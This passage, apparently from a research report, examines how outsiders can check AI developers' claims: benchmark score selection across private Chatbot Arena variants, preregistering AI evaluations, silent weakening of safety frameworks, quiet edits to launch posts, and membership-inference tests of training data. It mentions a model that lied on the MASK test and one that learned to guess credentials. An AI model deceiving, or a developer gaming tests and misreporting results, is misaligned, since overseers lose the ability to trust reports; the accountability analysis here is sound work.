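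In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 of the teams that had run the trials. One team objected to COMPare counting each time point as a separate outcome. The team's paper reported measures of depression and anxiety at several dates, and COMPare counted 21 unplanned outcomes, apparently most of the 25 it found across all three BMJ trials. Without this rule, a team could pick the most flattering date. But the averages don't distinguish between a paper that hides an embarrassing result and one that reports the same harmless measure at every visit.

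Another team argued that it had published its analysis plan before "unblinding", the point at which researchers learn which patients received which treatment. If so, it could not have based its choice of outcomes on which ones favoured the drug. Outsiders can check that a registry entry is older than the trial, but they have to trust the team about who saw the data and when.

The letters led The BMJ to print a 149-word correction to one trial. Annals also began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned. The registry had made the discrepancies easy to prove, but the journals mostly chose not to correct them.

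### Changes hidden behind the latest entry

An outsider who reads only the current version of a trial's registry entry can miss changes to its outcomes. Researchers examined the full registry histories of 1,746 randomised trials from German university medical centres that finished between 2009 and 2017 and had published results. In 23% of the trials, the team changed a primary outcome in the registry after the trial began. In 8% of the trials, the change was major, meaning the team added or dropped a primary outcome or exchanged one with a secondary outcome. Thirty-six trials had a major change after publication.

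The researchers then read the papers from 292 of the trials. In 41% of these, the paper's primary outcome differed from the latest registry entry. In another 14%, the paper agreed with the latest entry but the team had changed that entry during or after the trial, so a reader who compared the paper with the entry would have found nothing wrong. These hidden changes were major in 13 trials. Of the 161 trials with any discrepancy, only two had papers that mentioned it.

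Some of this is due to the broad definition of a discrepancy, which includes a team adding detail about how it would measure the same thing. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when comparing papers with entries, often because a paper didn't name its primary outcome. But even counting only major changes, 18% of the papers differed from the latest entry.

### Trials that never report

The newest official figure on missing results comes from March 2026. The FDA found that 29.6% of trials that very probably fall under the US law and have passed their deadline had submitted no results. The other 70.4% includes trials that reported late. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the agency didn't disclose which years it had examined.

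The FDA doesn't publish the share of trials that report on time, so outsiders built their own tracker. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* uses the registry's data to show which trials reported on time, reported late, or are overdue, and ranks the sponsors. It also estimates the fines the government could have imposed. Outsiders can check this because the registry has a completion date for each trial and a field for its results.

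Sponsors can exploit that dependence on the completion date. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier evidence that some teams left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results. The law also appears to cover fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023, according to Califf and colleagues.

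The FDA enforces trial-reporting rules lightly. On March 30, 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties listed eight formal notices and no fines, although the maximum fine is $15,107 a day, according to Mondaq. In *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, Russo (2026) reported that the agency sent two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma.

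The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines had petitioned the agency to publish its preliminary notices and impose fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish the notices but refused to commit to fines. Califf and colleagues defend the gradual approach, saying that notices have been very effective for the trials that received them. That may well be true, but very few trials receive a notice.

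The head of the FDA accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, more often see missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. Outsiders can't determine from the registry which explanation is right in a particular case, but they can find out which sponsor to ask.

### The best of ten equally good models

An AI developer has more results to choose from than a trial team does, because it can create many variants of a model, test them all and publish only the best score. Suppose ten variants are equally good, and each one's score differs from their true level only by chance, following a normal distribution. The chance that one variant scores less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true level is 93.3%, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The top score therefore has about a 50% chance of being at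 least 1.5 standard deviations too high, and on average it is about 1.54 standard deviations too high.

For example, on a test of 200 questions with a true score of 60%, the standard deviation of the measured score is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If each variant answers its own random set of questions, selection has the following effect.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard deviations | Average published score |
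|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 62.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65.3% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 66.9% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 67.8% |

The gain would be smaller if all the variants answered the same questions, because they would share some of their luck. In either case, the published score would be genuine, since the chosen model did get those answers right, but the developer would have left out the other scores. If the developer tested the winner again on new questions, its expected score would fall back to 60%.

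### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Chatbot Arena, then the best-known ranking of AI models, of allowing this kind of selection. Arena users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh and colleagues found that some developers had tested several private variants at once and could then choose which to publish. By their count, Meta tested 27 variants from January to March 2025, shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period. Including Arena's separate ranking for images raised Meta's total to 43.

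They found the variants by collecting battles from the site, so they could not see the final private scores or measure what Meta had gained. Instead they ran an experiment with models from Cohere, where many of them worked. They entered two identical copies of one model without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

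Arena, the company that runs the ranking, answered that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the higher score is exploiting that noise. If the reported margins are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average.

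The two sides disagreed more sharply about how much a developer could gain. The paper's main text reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but a summary in the same paper still reports about 100 points from ten. Arena dismissed the larger figure as based on an arbitrary assumption, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the arithmetic above, the 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, and Arena's figure implies about 5.

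Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two sides count different things. Singh and colleagues describe variants that can differ in real quality as well as luck, and Arena considers it a good thing if testing helps a developer find its best model. Unlike a gain from quality, a gain from luck fades as new users vote on the released model. If Arena kept the original 3,000 votes and added 3,000 new ones, an 11-point bias would fall to about 5.5. This is a good defence of the long-run ranking, although a developer may care most about the headlines on launch day. The result of a fixed test in a system card isn't corrected in this way, because it receives no new votes.

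They also disputed whether the system was fair. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and suspected that only some developers knew they could test variants privately. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Cohere's models compete on the ranking that Arena runs.

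The blogger and software developer Simon Willison thought Arena skipped the most interesting point in its initial reply, that letting companies test dozens of models and publish only the best score encourages them to game the ranking. He added that hiding the other scores makes it harder to judge how well each company builds useful models. A developer that needed 27 attempts to reach a score looks the same on the public ranking as one that needed a single attempt.

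Arena has changed some of its rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score is "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 new votes. The company also promised a public list of retired models. It now logs changes to its methods in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which it was still updating in October 2026. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, nobody can stop the testing of a public model once it begins, and Arena publishes the score.

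Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently. Under its 2025 policy, Arena instead sends an unreleased model's score privately to the developer, which can also withdraw the model before the test ends. Arena now also sells such testing, according to the company-research site Sacra, so it has a commercial reason to keep the results private.

With Llama 4, it was also unclear which model had been ranked. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the downloadable version to the ranking. Even a complete list of scores would mislead readers who assumed that the tested model was the one they could use.

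### Registered tests of AI

AI has no registry like ClinicalTrials.gov that carries a legal duty to report. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require researchers to register experiments either. It recommends registration, while acknowledging that scientists in other fields find that it adds stress and lengthens projects. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that reviewers at least ask how many configurations researchers tried. Carro, Burnell and colleagues have drafted a registration protocol for AI evaluations called PREP-Eval. STREAM gives full credit on one criterion only to cards that state whether the developer registered beforehand how it would interpret the results.

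For red teaming, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers register the types of harm, the sampling method, the decision rule and the failure rate they want to be able to detect. Registering the failure rate prevents a developer from presenting a small test as reassuring. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts. With 300, they would miss it about three times in four. If the developer had registered one in 1,000 as its target, a reader could see that 300 attempts were too few.

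Some researchers already register their own AI experiments. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it produces a statistically significant result. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered their method and a rule for choosing future models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They then ran the confirmatory test on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards, and exploratory follow-ups on five later models.

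Researchers might run a test before registering it, but outsiders can rule this out by registering the test before the model exists. This works less well for developers, who have access to their models long before release. A developer would have to register before training finished, and readers would need some way to confirm when training finished.

*Aegix Pulse* (2026) applies registration to a system that its developers keep improving. They set the test cases, scoring rules and stopping conditions in advance, limited how many times they could modify the system, and kept every failed attempt. If they used the formal test cases to tune a new version, they could not present results on those cases as independent evidence. Developers routinely break this last rule with most AI benchmarks by running the same public questions on one version after another.

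A registered plan rarely stays unchanged. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how test rules affect rankings, records 147 amendments and four defective launches that the researchers halted, and keeps every negative result. Under the CONSORT guidelines, trial teams should declare such changes, which is much better than hiding them. But a reader would have to do a lot of work to find out whether any of the 147 amendments favoured a particular result.

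### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

A clinical trial is hard to run in secret because it needs patients, doctors and usually an ethics committee. It may also cost millions of dollars, so a sponsor will rarely run it ten times to get a better result. But a developer can repeat many AI tests in an afternoon without anyone outside the company knowing.

| | Clinical trial | AI test | What an AI registry would need |
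|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The first patient enrols, with witnesses outside the sponsor | The developer can run the test first and register it later | Test questions that the developer can't see in advance |
| Attempts | Usually one | Often many, on different variants | A count of all runs and variants |
| Subject | A specified treatment | A model whose weights, safeguards and instructions can change | A rule for which version counts, and a hash of its weights |
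| Deadline | One year after completion | A new model may replace the old one within months | Results by the date of release |

The 21 days that US law allows for registering a clinical trial would make an AI registry almost worthless, because a developer could have its results long before then. Developers also run tests constantly during training, and a registry that listed all of them would make the important ones hard to find. A more useful registry would list the tests that a developer intends to rely on when deciding whether a model is safe to release, along with the scores that would change its decision. Safety frameworks already set some of these thresholds in advance, although developers can revise them.

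Registration need not prevent a developer from trying other tests or dropping bad ones. Anthropic found by unplanned observation that its model had learned to guess credentials, and it could still report such a finding as exploratory. It could also drop its test on evading DNA screening, but the registry would record the date and reason, so readers could check whether the decision came before or after an unfavorable score.

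Developers would also need a reason to register their tests. Trial registration became common largely because leading medical journals announced in 2005 that they would not consider unregistered trials. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no editor can reject them. A regulator or a large customer could instead give less weight to unregistered results, and COMPare suggests that it would need to check the entries itself rather than rely on the developer to do so.

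The most practical safeguard against secret attempts at a test may be to have someone other than the developer hold the questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access, mainly because models can become too familiar with public ones. The same body could also log each time a developer used its questions, and a system card could then report the number of attempts beside the score.

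## Comparing versions to find undisclosed changes

A safety framework is the closest thing most AI developers have to a registered plan. Unlike ClinicalTrials.gov, though, a company's website may not keep every old version.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI set a limit in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that xAI replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk in June 2026 and published no account of the revision, so a reader needs the earlier text to learn that the limit existed.

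### Matching the commitments

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared them in four steps:

1. Save every version with its hash, along with whatever the developer published about the revision.
2. Split each version into commitments, meaning statements in which the developer undertakes to do something, however tentatively.
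3. Look for each commitment in the next version and mark it as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document. Mark new commitments as added.
4. For each material change, read only the developer's own account of the revision, and decide whether a reader would learn from it that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

The hash helps because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most were trivial; Google, for example, corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname. Meta's was more serious. Its framework had covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, but by March 28, 2025, a new file with the same version number covered only models that exceed them.

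A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who is involved, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what happens after a given result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a commitment without changing its strength isn't. If a change strengthens one part of a commitment and weakens another, Zhu counts it as a weakening.

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Developer's account | Mark |
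|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not to release a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold | To release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Describes the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | To discuss improving the framework every six months | To do so at least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI progress accelerating, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | The same threshold with no number, compared with "historical rates" | Definitions "sharpened" | Partly announced |
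| OpenAI | To "continue to enable external research and government access" | An optional clause on third-party evaluation | Nothing | Silent |

Google's change removed a number similar to the one in Anthropic's acceleration claim, so outsiders can no longer ask how close Google is to a factor of 2.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu calculates the share of material changes that a developer's account doesn't identify, in two forms:

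- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

A change is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment that changed, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change.

The study traced 710 commitment instances across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, counting a commitment again in each pair where it appeared. The pairs come from seven developers, because the other five had published only one numbered or dated version. Four of the pairs are xAI's and had no account of the changes, so the rates cover the remaining eight. Those eight pairs had 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 30% (118 ÷ 392), while the strict rate also counts the partly announced ones and is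 64% (252 ÷ 392).

| Revision | Form of account | Words | Listed items | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
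| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Leaving out xAI makes the totals look better and lets a developer avoid a bad score by explaining nothing. xAI's four revisions contained 88 material changes, and counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

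The rates also depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. A changelog often describes a whole section in one line, so splitting that section into more commitments raises the count of silent changes. When Zhu counted sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### Narratives, lists and redlines

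In Zhu's study, 70% of changes were silent under the strict standard in the three revisions with a narrative account, compared with 61% in the five with an itemised one. To see whether chance could produce this gap, Zhu tried all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as narrative. About one in eight of these labellings produced a gap at least as large (p = 0.13), so the apparent advantage of itemised accounts may be due to chance.

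The strict rate correlated more strongly with the number of items in an account (rank correlation −0.58) than with its length in words (−0.24). Accounts with more items tended to leave less out, but this is also weak evidence. With eight pairs, a rank correlation has to be about 0.74 in either direction to pass the usual 5% threshold, and the correlation for items shrank to −0.13 when Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes.

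The content of the items probably matters more than their number. Google's update to version 3.1 and Microsoft's 2026 revision each came with six items, but Google's account identified 14 of 27 changes and Microsoft's 3 of 21. Google's was the only one of the eight accounts to identify more than half, an exception to Zhu's statement that nothing short of a redline did.

A redline is a copy of the document with every insertion and deletion marked. Only Anthropic publishes them. Zhu's list of versions shows redlines for five of Anthropic's eight revisions, though the paper's text gives the total number of revisions as seven. Zhu traced one of these five, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five. Using only Anthropic's changelog and version history, Zhu classed two of the five changes as undisclosed under the strict standard and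 one under the lenient standard. The changelog and version history completely omitted that one, which concerned which internal models need a risk report.

Zhu gives every redlined revision a rate of zero because all the edits are visible. This is generous, since the redline didn't state the direction of those two changes either. A changelog with the same omission would get only partial credit, and by that standard the redline's strict rate would be 40%. Readers can often work out the direction from the old and new wording, but they first have to find the important edits, and six of the 15 marked passages here were purely editorial.

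Redlines are also less helpful when a developer reorganises the whole document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) presents two 2025 drafts of a model framework side by side. The later draft numbers the sections, rewrites much of the summary and adds a place for a changelog. A reader who finds a commitment missing from one section has to search the others before concluding that it is gone.

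Anyone who has both versions can make a redline with ordinary software, so access to the old text matters more than the developer's own redline, which mainly saves the reader time.

### Weakened commitments

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share falls to 70% if changes that went in both directions are left out. Developers also added 173 commitments, so the frameworks didn't necessarily become weaker overall.

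Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If direction made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time, but that calculation treats every change as independent. Changes in the same revision share an account and usually an author, which is why Zhu did not rely on this kind of test when comparing formats. Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs, though four of those seven had four or fewer strengthenings.

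Under the lenient standard, the difference nearly disappears. Developers left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings completely unmentioned. But they were more often vague about the weakenings, as when Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" a schedule it had made half as frequent.

None of this shows that anyone meant to hide a change. Staff may describe a revision by its main themes and overlook specific commitments, or they may be more enthusiastic about the parts they added. Zhu thinks the pattern fits organisations that advertise their new rules and say less about the ones they loosen, but explicitly declines to infer a motive.

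### How reliable is the coding?

Language models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu. A Claude model did the first pass, three complete repeats and a blind recoding of 249 disputed entries, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Zhu wrote the coding rules, had the hypothesis in mind and settled the disputes. Agreement between the models suggests that different readers can follow the rules, but it doesn't confirm that the rules capture what a human reader would notice.

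The coders found it hard to distinguish announced changes from partly announced ones. On the three-way choice between announced, partly announced and silent, the two additional models' agreement with Zhu's final marks was 0.59 and 0.60 out of 1, below the 0.667 normally required for even tentative conclusions. They agreed on 94% of cases when the question was only whether a change was silent.

The lenient rate still depended heavily on interpretation. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mostly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is the safer figure to quote.

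Some of the final marks favour the developers. Anthropic dropped a promise to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances. Zhu marked the change as announced because the company had written that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Few readers would have guessed from that phrase that Anthropic had dropped the deletion promise.

Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's two revisions contained 165 of the 392 changes. Any bias towards Anthropic would have a limited effect on the total, because the strict rate for the other developers is 66%.

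### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification", so the developer is the first to decide whether a change counts.

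The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has stricter rules, under which every update to a framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing "how and why" the company changed it. The company must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. The same rules on changelogs and deadlines apply to model reports, which contain the risk assessment for a particular model. Companies must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is about to replace it.

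But the code is voluntary, and it gives the public much less information than it gives the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories commit to publishing summaries of their frameworks and model reports "as necessary". The AI Office could calculate a silent revision rate for every signatory from the documents it receives, while an outside researcher might have only the summaries to compare.

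Neither the law nor the code explicitly requires developers to list every changed commitment. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes the company's main reason for version 3.0, a "collective action problem" in which careful developers pause while less careful ones continue. Anthropic explained this reason at length but did not disclose 27 of the revision's 86 material changes, even under the lenient standard. One of them removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Engadget also observes that the announcement didn't mention pressure on the company from the Pentagon. Comparing versions can reveal undisclosed changes, but it can't show whether a developer left out a reason for them.

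The strict rate of undisclosed changes was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and 67% for the five completed after. With so few revisions, these rates are weak evidence about the law's effect.

Zhu proposes that developers be required to list each material change to a commitment, state its direction and let readers check the list against the text. A redline would be enough for that check. Such a list would be clearly better than a justification, because an outsider could prove that an item was missing. The developer would still decide which changes were material, but outsiders could challenge that decision.

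The duty would work only if the old versions stayed public. The changelog for Anthropic's separate compliance framework records four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. It includes two revisions of the threshold for automated research, the subject of the disputed acceleration claim. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from its portal, so readers can't check the company's description of the changes.

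Companies could also avoid such a duty by moving commitments between documents. Gallagher, whose article draws on monitoring by the nonprofit Midas Project, argues that Anthropic wrote the compliance framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with the California law and the EU code, according to the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. A rule that covered only the compliance document might not apply to changes in the commitments outsiders care about most.

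California's law lets AI developers publish a revised framework up to 30 days after changing it, by which time public objections may be too late to affect a release decision. TikTok, by contrast, announced changes to its community guidelines 30 days before they took effect in September 2025, according to Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures*.

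### Monitors and quiet edits

Several organisations now save policy documents so that outsiders don't have to rely on the companies' own archives. The Midas Project's Watchtower logs apparent violations of AI companies' safety policies and changes to those policies, including unannounced ones. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* has checked documents from AI services twice a day since November 2025 and covers 56 documents from 12 services. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* tracks 59 AI platforms, and anyone can browse old versions of their documents for free.

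Automatic monitoring produces many trivial alerts. ConductAtlas flagged an edit to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card page that replaced links to two older posts with a link to newer safety material. It rated the edit as low severity but described it as "removing references to specific prior security incidents", which sounds worse than a change to a list of suggested reading. In a note that ConductAtlas preserved, OpenAI openly disclosed a more substantial edit to the same card, writing that it had added information about safeguards on April 24, 2026, the day after publication.

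OpenAI was less open about an edit to its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI published the post, withdrew it, and later republished it with different test figures that seemed to favour Astra. OpenAI first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage. It finally told Fortune that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the test figures. The new figures may have been corrections, but the two versions alone can't show which set was right.

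Regular monitoring would probably have missed the first version. The link was failing by 3:32 p.m., so the post was available for about 90 minutes at most. A monitor that checks every 12 hours would have about a one-in-eight chance of catching it.

Sometimes a developer discloses a change where few people will look. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article by the journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, reported that the company had dropped a 2023 promise that it would define its next safety level, ASL-4, before moving ahead with models at the level below. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The journalist later clarified that the company's version history page didn't highlight the change, but a redline linked from the page discussed it. Whether a change counts as undisclosed can therefore depend on how many documents readers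 are expected to check.

A developer can also change a model without updating its documents. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk tests, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier tests applied. It later said it had also done further safety tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on the new model. The timing supports that suspicion but doesn't prove it, because longer reasoning can also raise scores.

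Outsiders can look for undisclosed changes by repeatedly giving a model the same requests. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked which of more than 400 social issues led OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models to refuse a request. The researchers found that their system could detect changes in company policy, including some that the companies had not announced. This method needs only black-box access. However, a model update can also alter refusals without any change in policy, so a researcher who finds a shift still has to ask the company what caused it.

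## Claims about training data: dataset inference and proofs of training

Outsiders can also test a developer's claims about training data by querying its model, but only if the claims are specific enough. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that its data processing "includes rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) quotes this as an example of a claim that readers have to accept on the company's reputation. OpenAI also wrote that filtering reduces the personal information in the data. A test could hardly contradict either statement, because OpenAI didn't say how much the filters removed or missed.

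Since August 2, 2025, EU law has required a company that releases a new general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form.

| Part of the form | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| General information | The company, the model, and the types and rough amounts of data |
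| Public datasets | Which ones it used |
| Private datasets | Whether it used data that isn't public, such as licensed collections |
| Crawled websites | Which sites it collected, and the names of its crawlers (the programs that collect pages) |
| User data | Whether it trained on data from its own users |
| Synthetic and other data | Which models generated data for it, and any remaining sources |
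| Processing | How it respects opt-outs by copyright holders and removes illegal content |

The summaries give amounts of data only in broad bands. Maynard, who compiles the summaries into a dataset, can rank the bands only from 1 to 3, and thinks the form is designed to limit how much any single summary can reveal.

### The first summaries

Large developers did not use the form at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* notes that OpenAI and Google described the data only very briefly in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, much as they had for earlier models. Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggests that companies were exploiting a legal grey area, since the Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026.

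Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. They graded these with 242 questions, some about transparency (whether the information was clear and complete) and others about usefulness (whether readers could find, understand and act on it).

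| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% | Every field filled in or marked as not applicable |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% | Descriptions of public datasets left to other documents |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% | Only licensed data reported |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% | A field missing from the part on synthetic data |
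| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% | No details about user data |

The form asks whether the developer used public data, and Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure whether Microsoft meant the document as its official summary.

The grades don't measure whether the answers are true. Much of the form didn't apply to Bria AI because it reported using only licensed data, and the scoring skips questions that don't apply. A developer that falsely denied crawling the web would have fewer fields to fill in and could still get full marks for that part.

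Many more summaries had appeared by the time enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, so readers couldn't look up which pages it contained. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter out illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with another 46 models apparently lacking one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 get a C and a D+. Most of the top grades went to small developers with open models.

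The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is higher. However, WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the Commission will not itself audit the content of the summaries, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of scientists. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent requests for information that also covered copyright.

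California's AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" of training datasets. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of their drawings. A summary might name a source the illustrator could check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. In November, xAI asked an appeals court to block enforcement of the law against it.

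### Testing a single text

If a summary of the training data doesn't show whether a particular record was included, someone can try a membership inference test, which uses the model to estimate whether it was. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, developed such tests for models that sort records into categories. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, so learning that someone's record was included could reveal something about their health.

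The simplest test for a language model uses the probability it assigns to each word of a text. If the model predicts the text unusually well, the tester concludes that the text was in the training data. But a model can also predict clichés in a text it was not trained on. A refinement called Min-K% Prob therefore uses only the words to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, such as an unusual name, because these are hard to predict without training on the text.

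Even this refined test hardly works on large models. Developers train them on trillions of tokens, often using each text only once, so a single text leaves little trace. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's training data, the Pile, is public, and so are the texts that its creators randomly held out of training.

Maini and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On a popular set of Wikipedia articles, the AUC was close to 0.7, but the training articles in that set came from before 2023 and the unseen ones from after. When they compared training articles with unseen articles from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5. When they compared two sets of articles that Pythia had never seen, one from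 each period, it rose to 0.7 again, so the test was distinguishing old articles from new ones.

Membership tests also often flag records that merely resemble a training record, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They describe an auditor who presents a positive result in court and an accused developer who discredits it by showing how often the test is wrong about similar records.

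### Dataset inference

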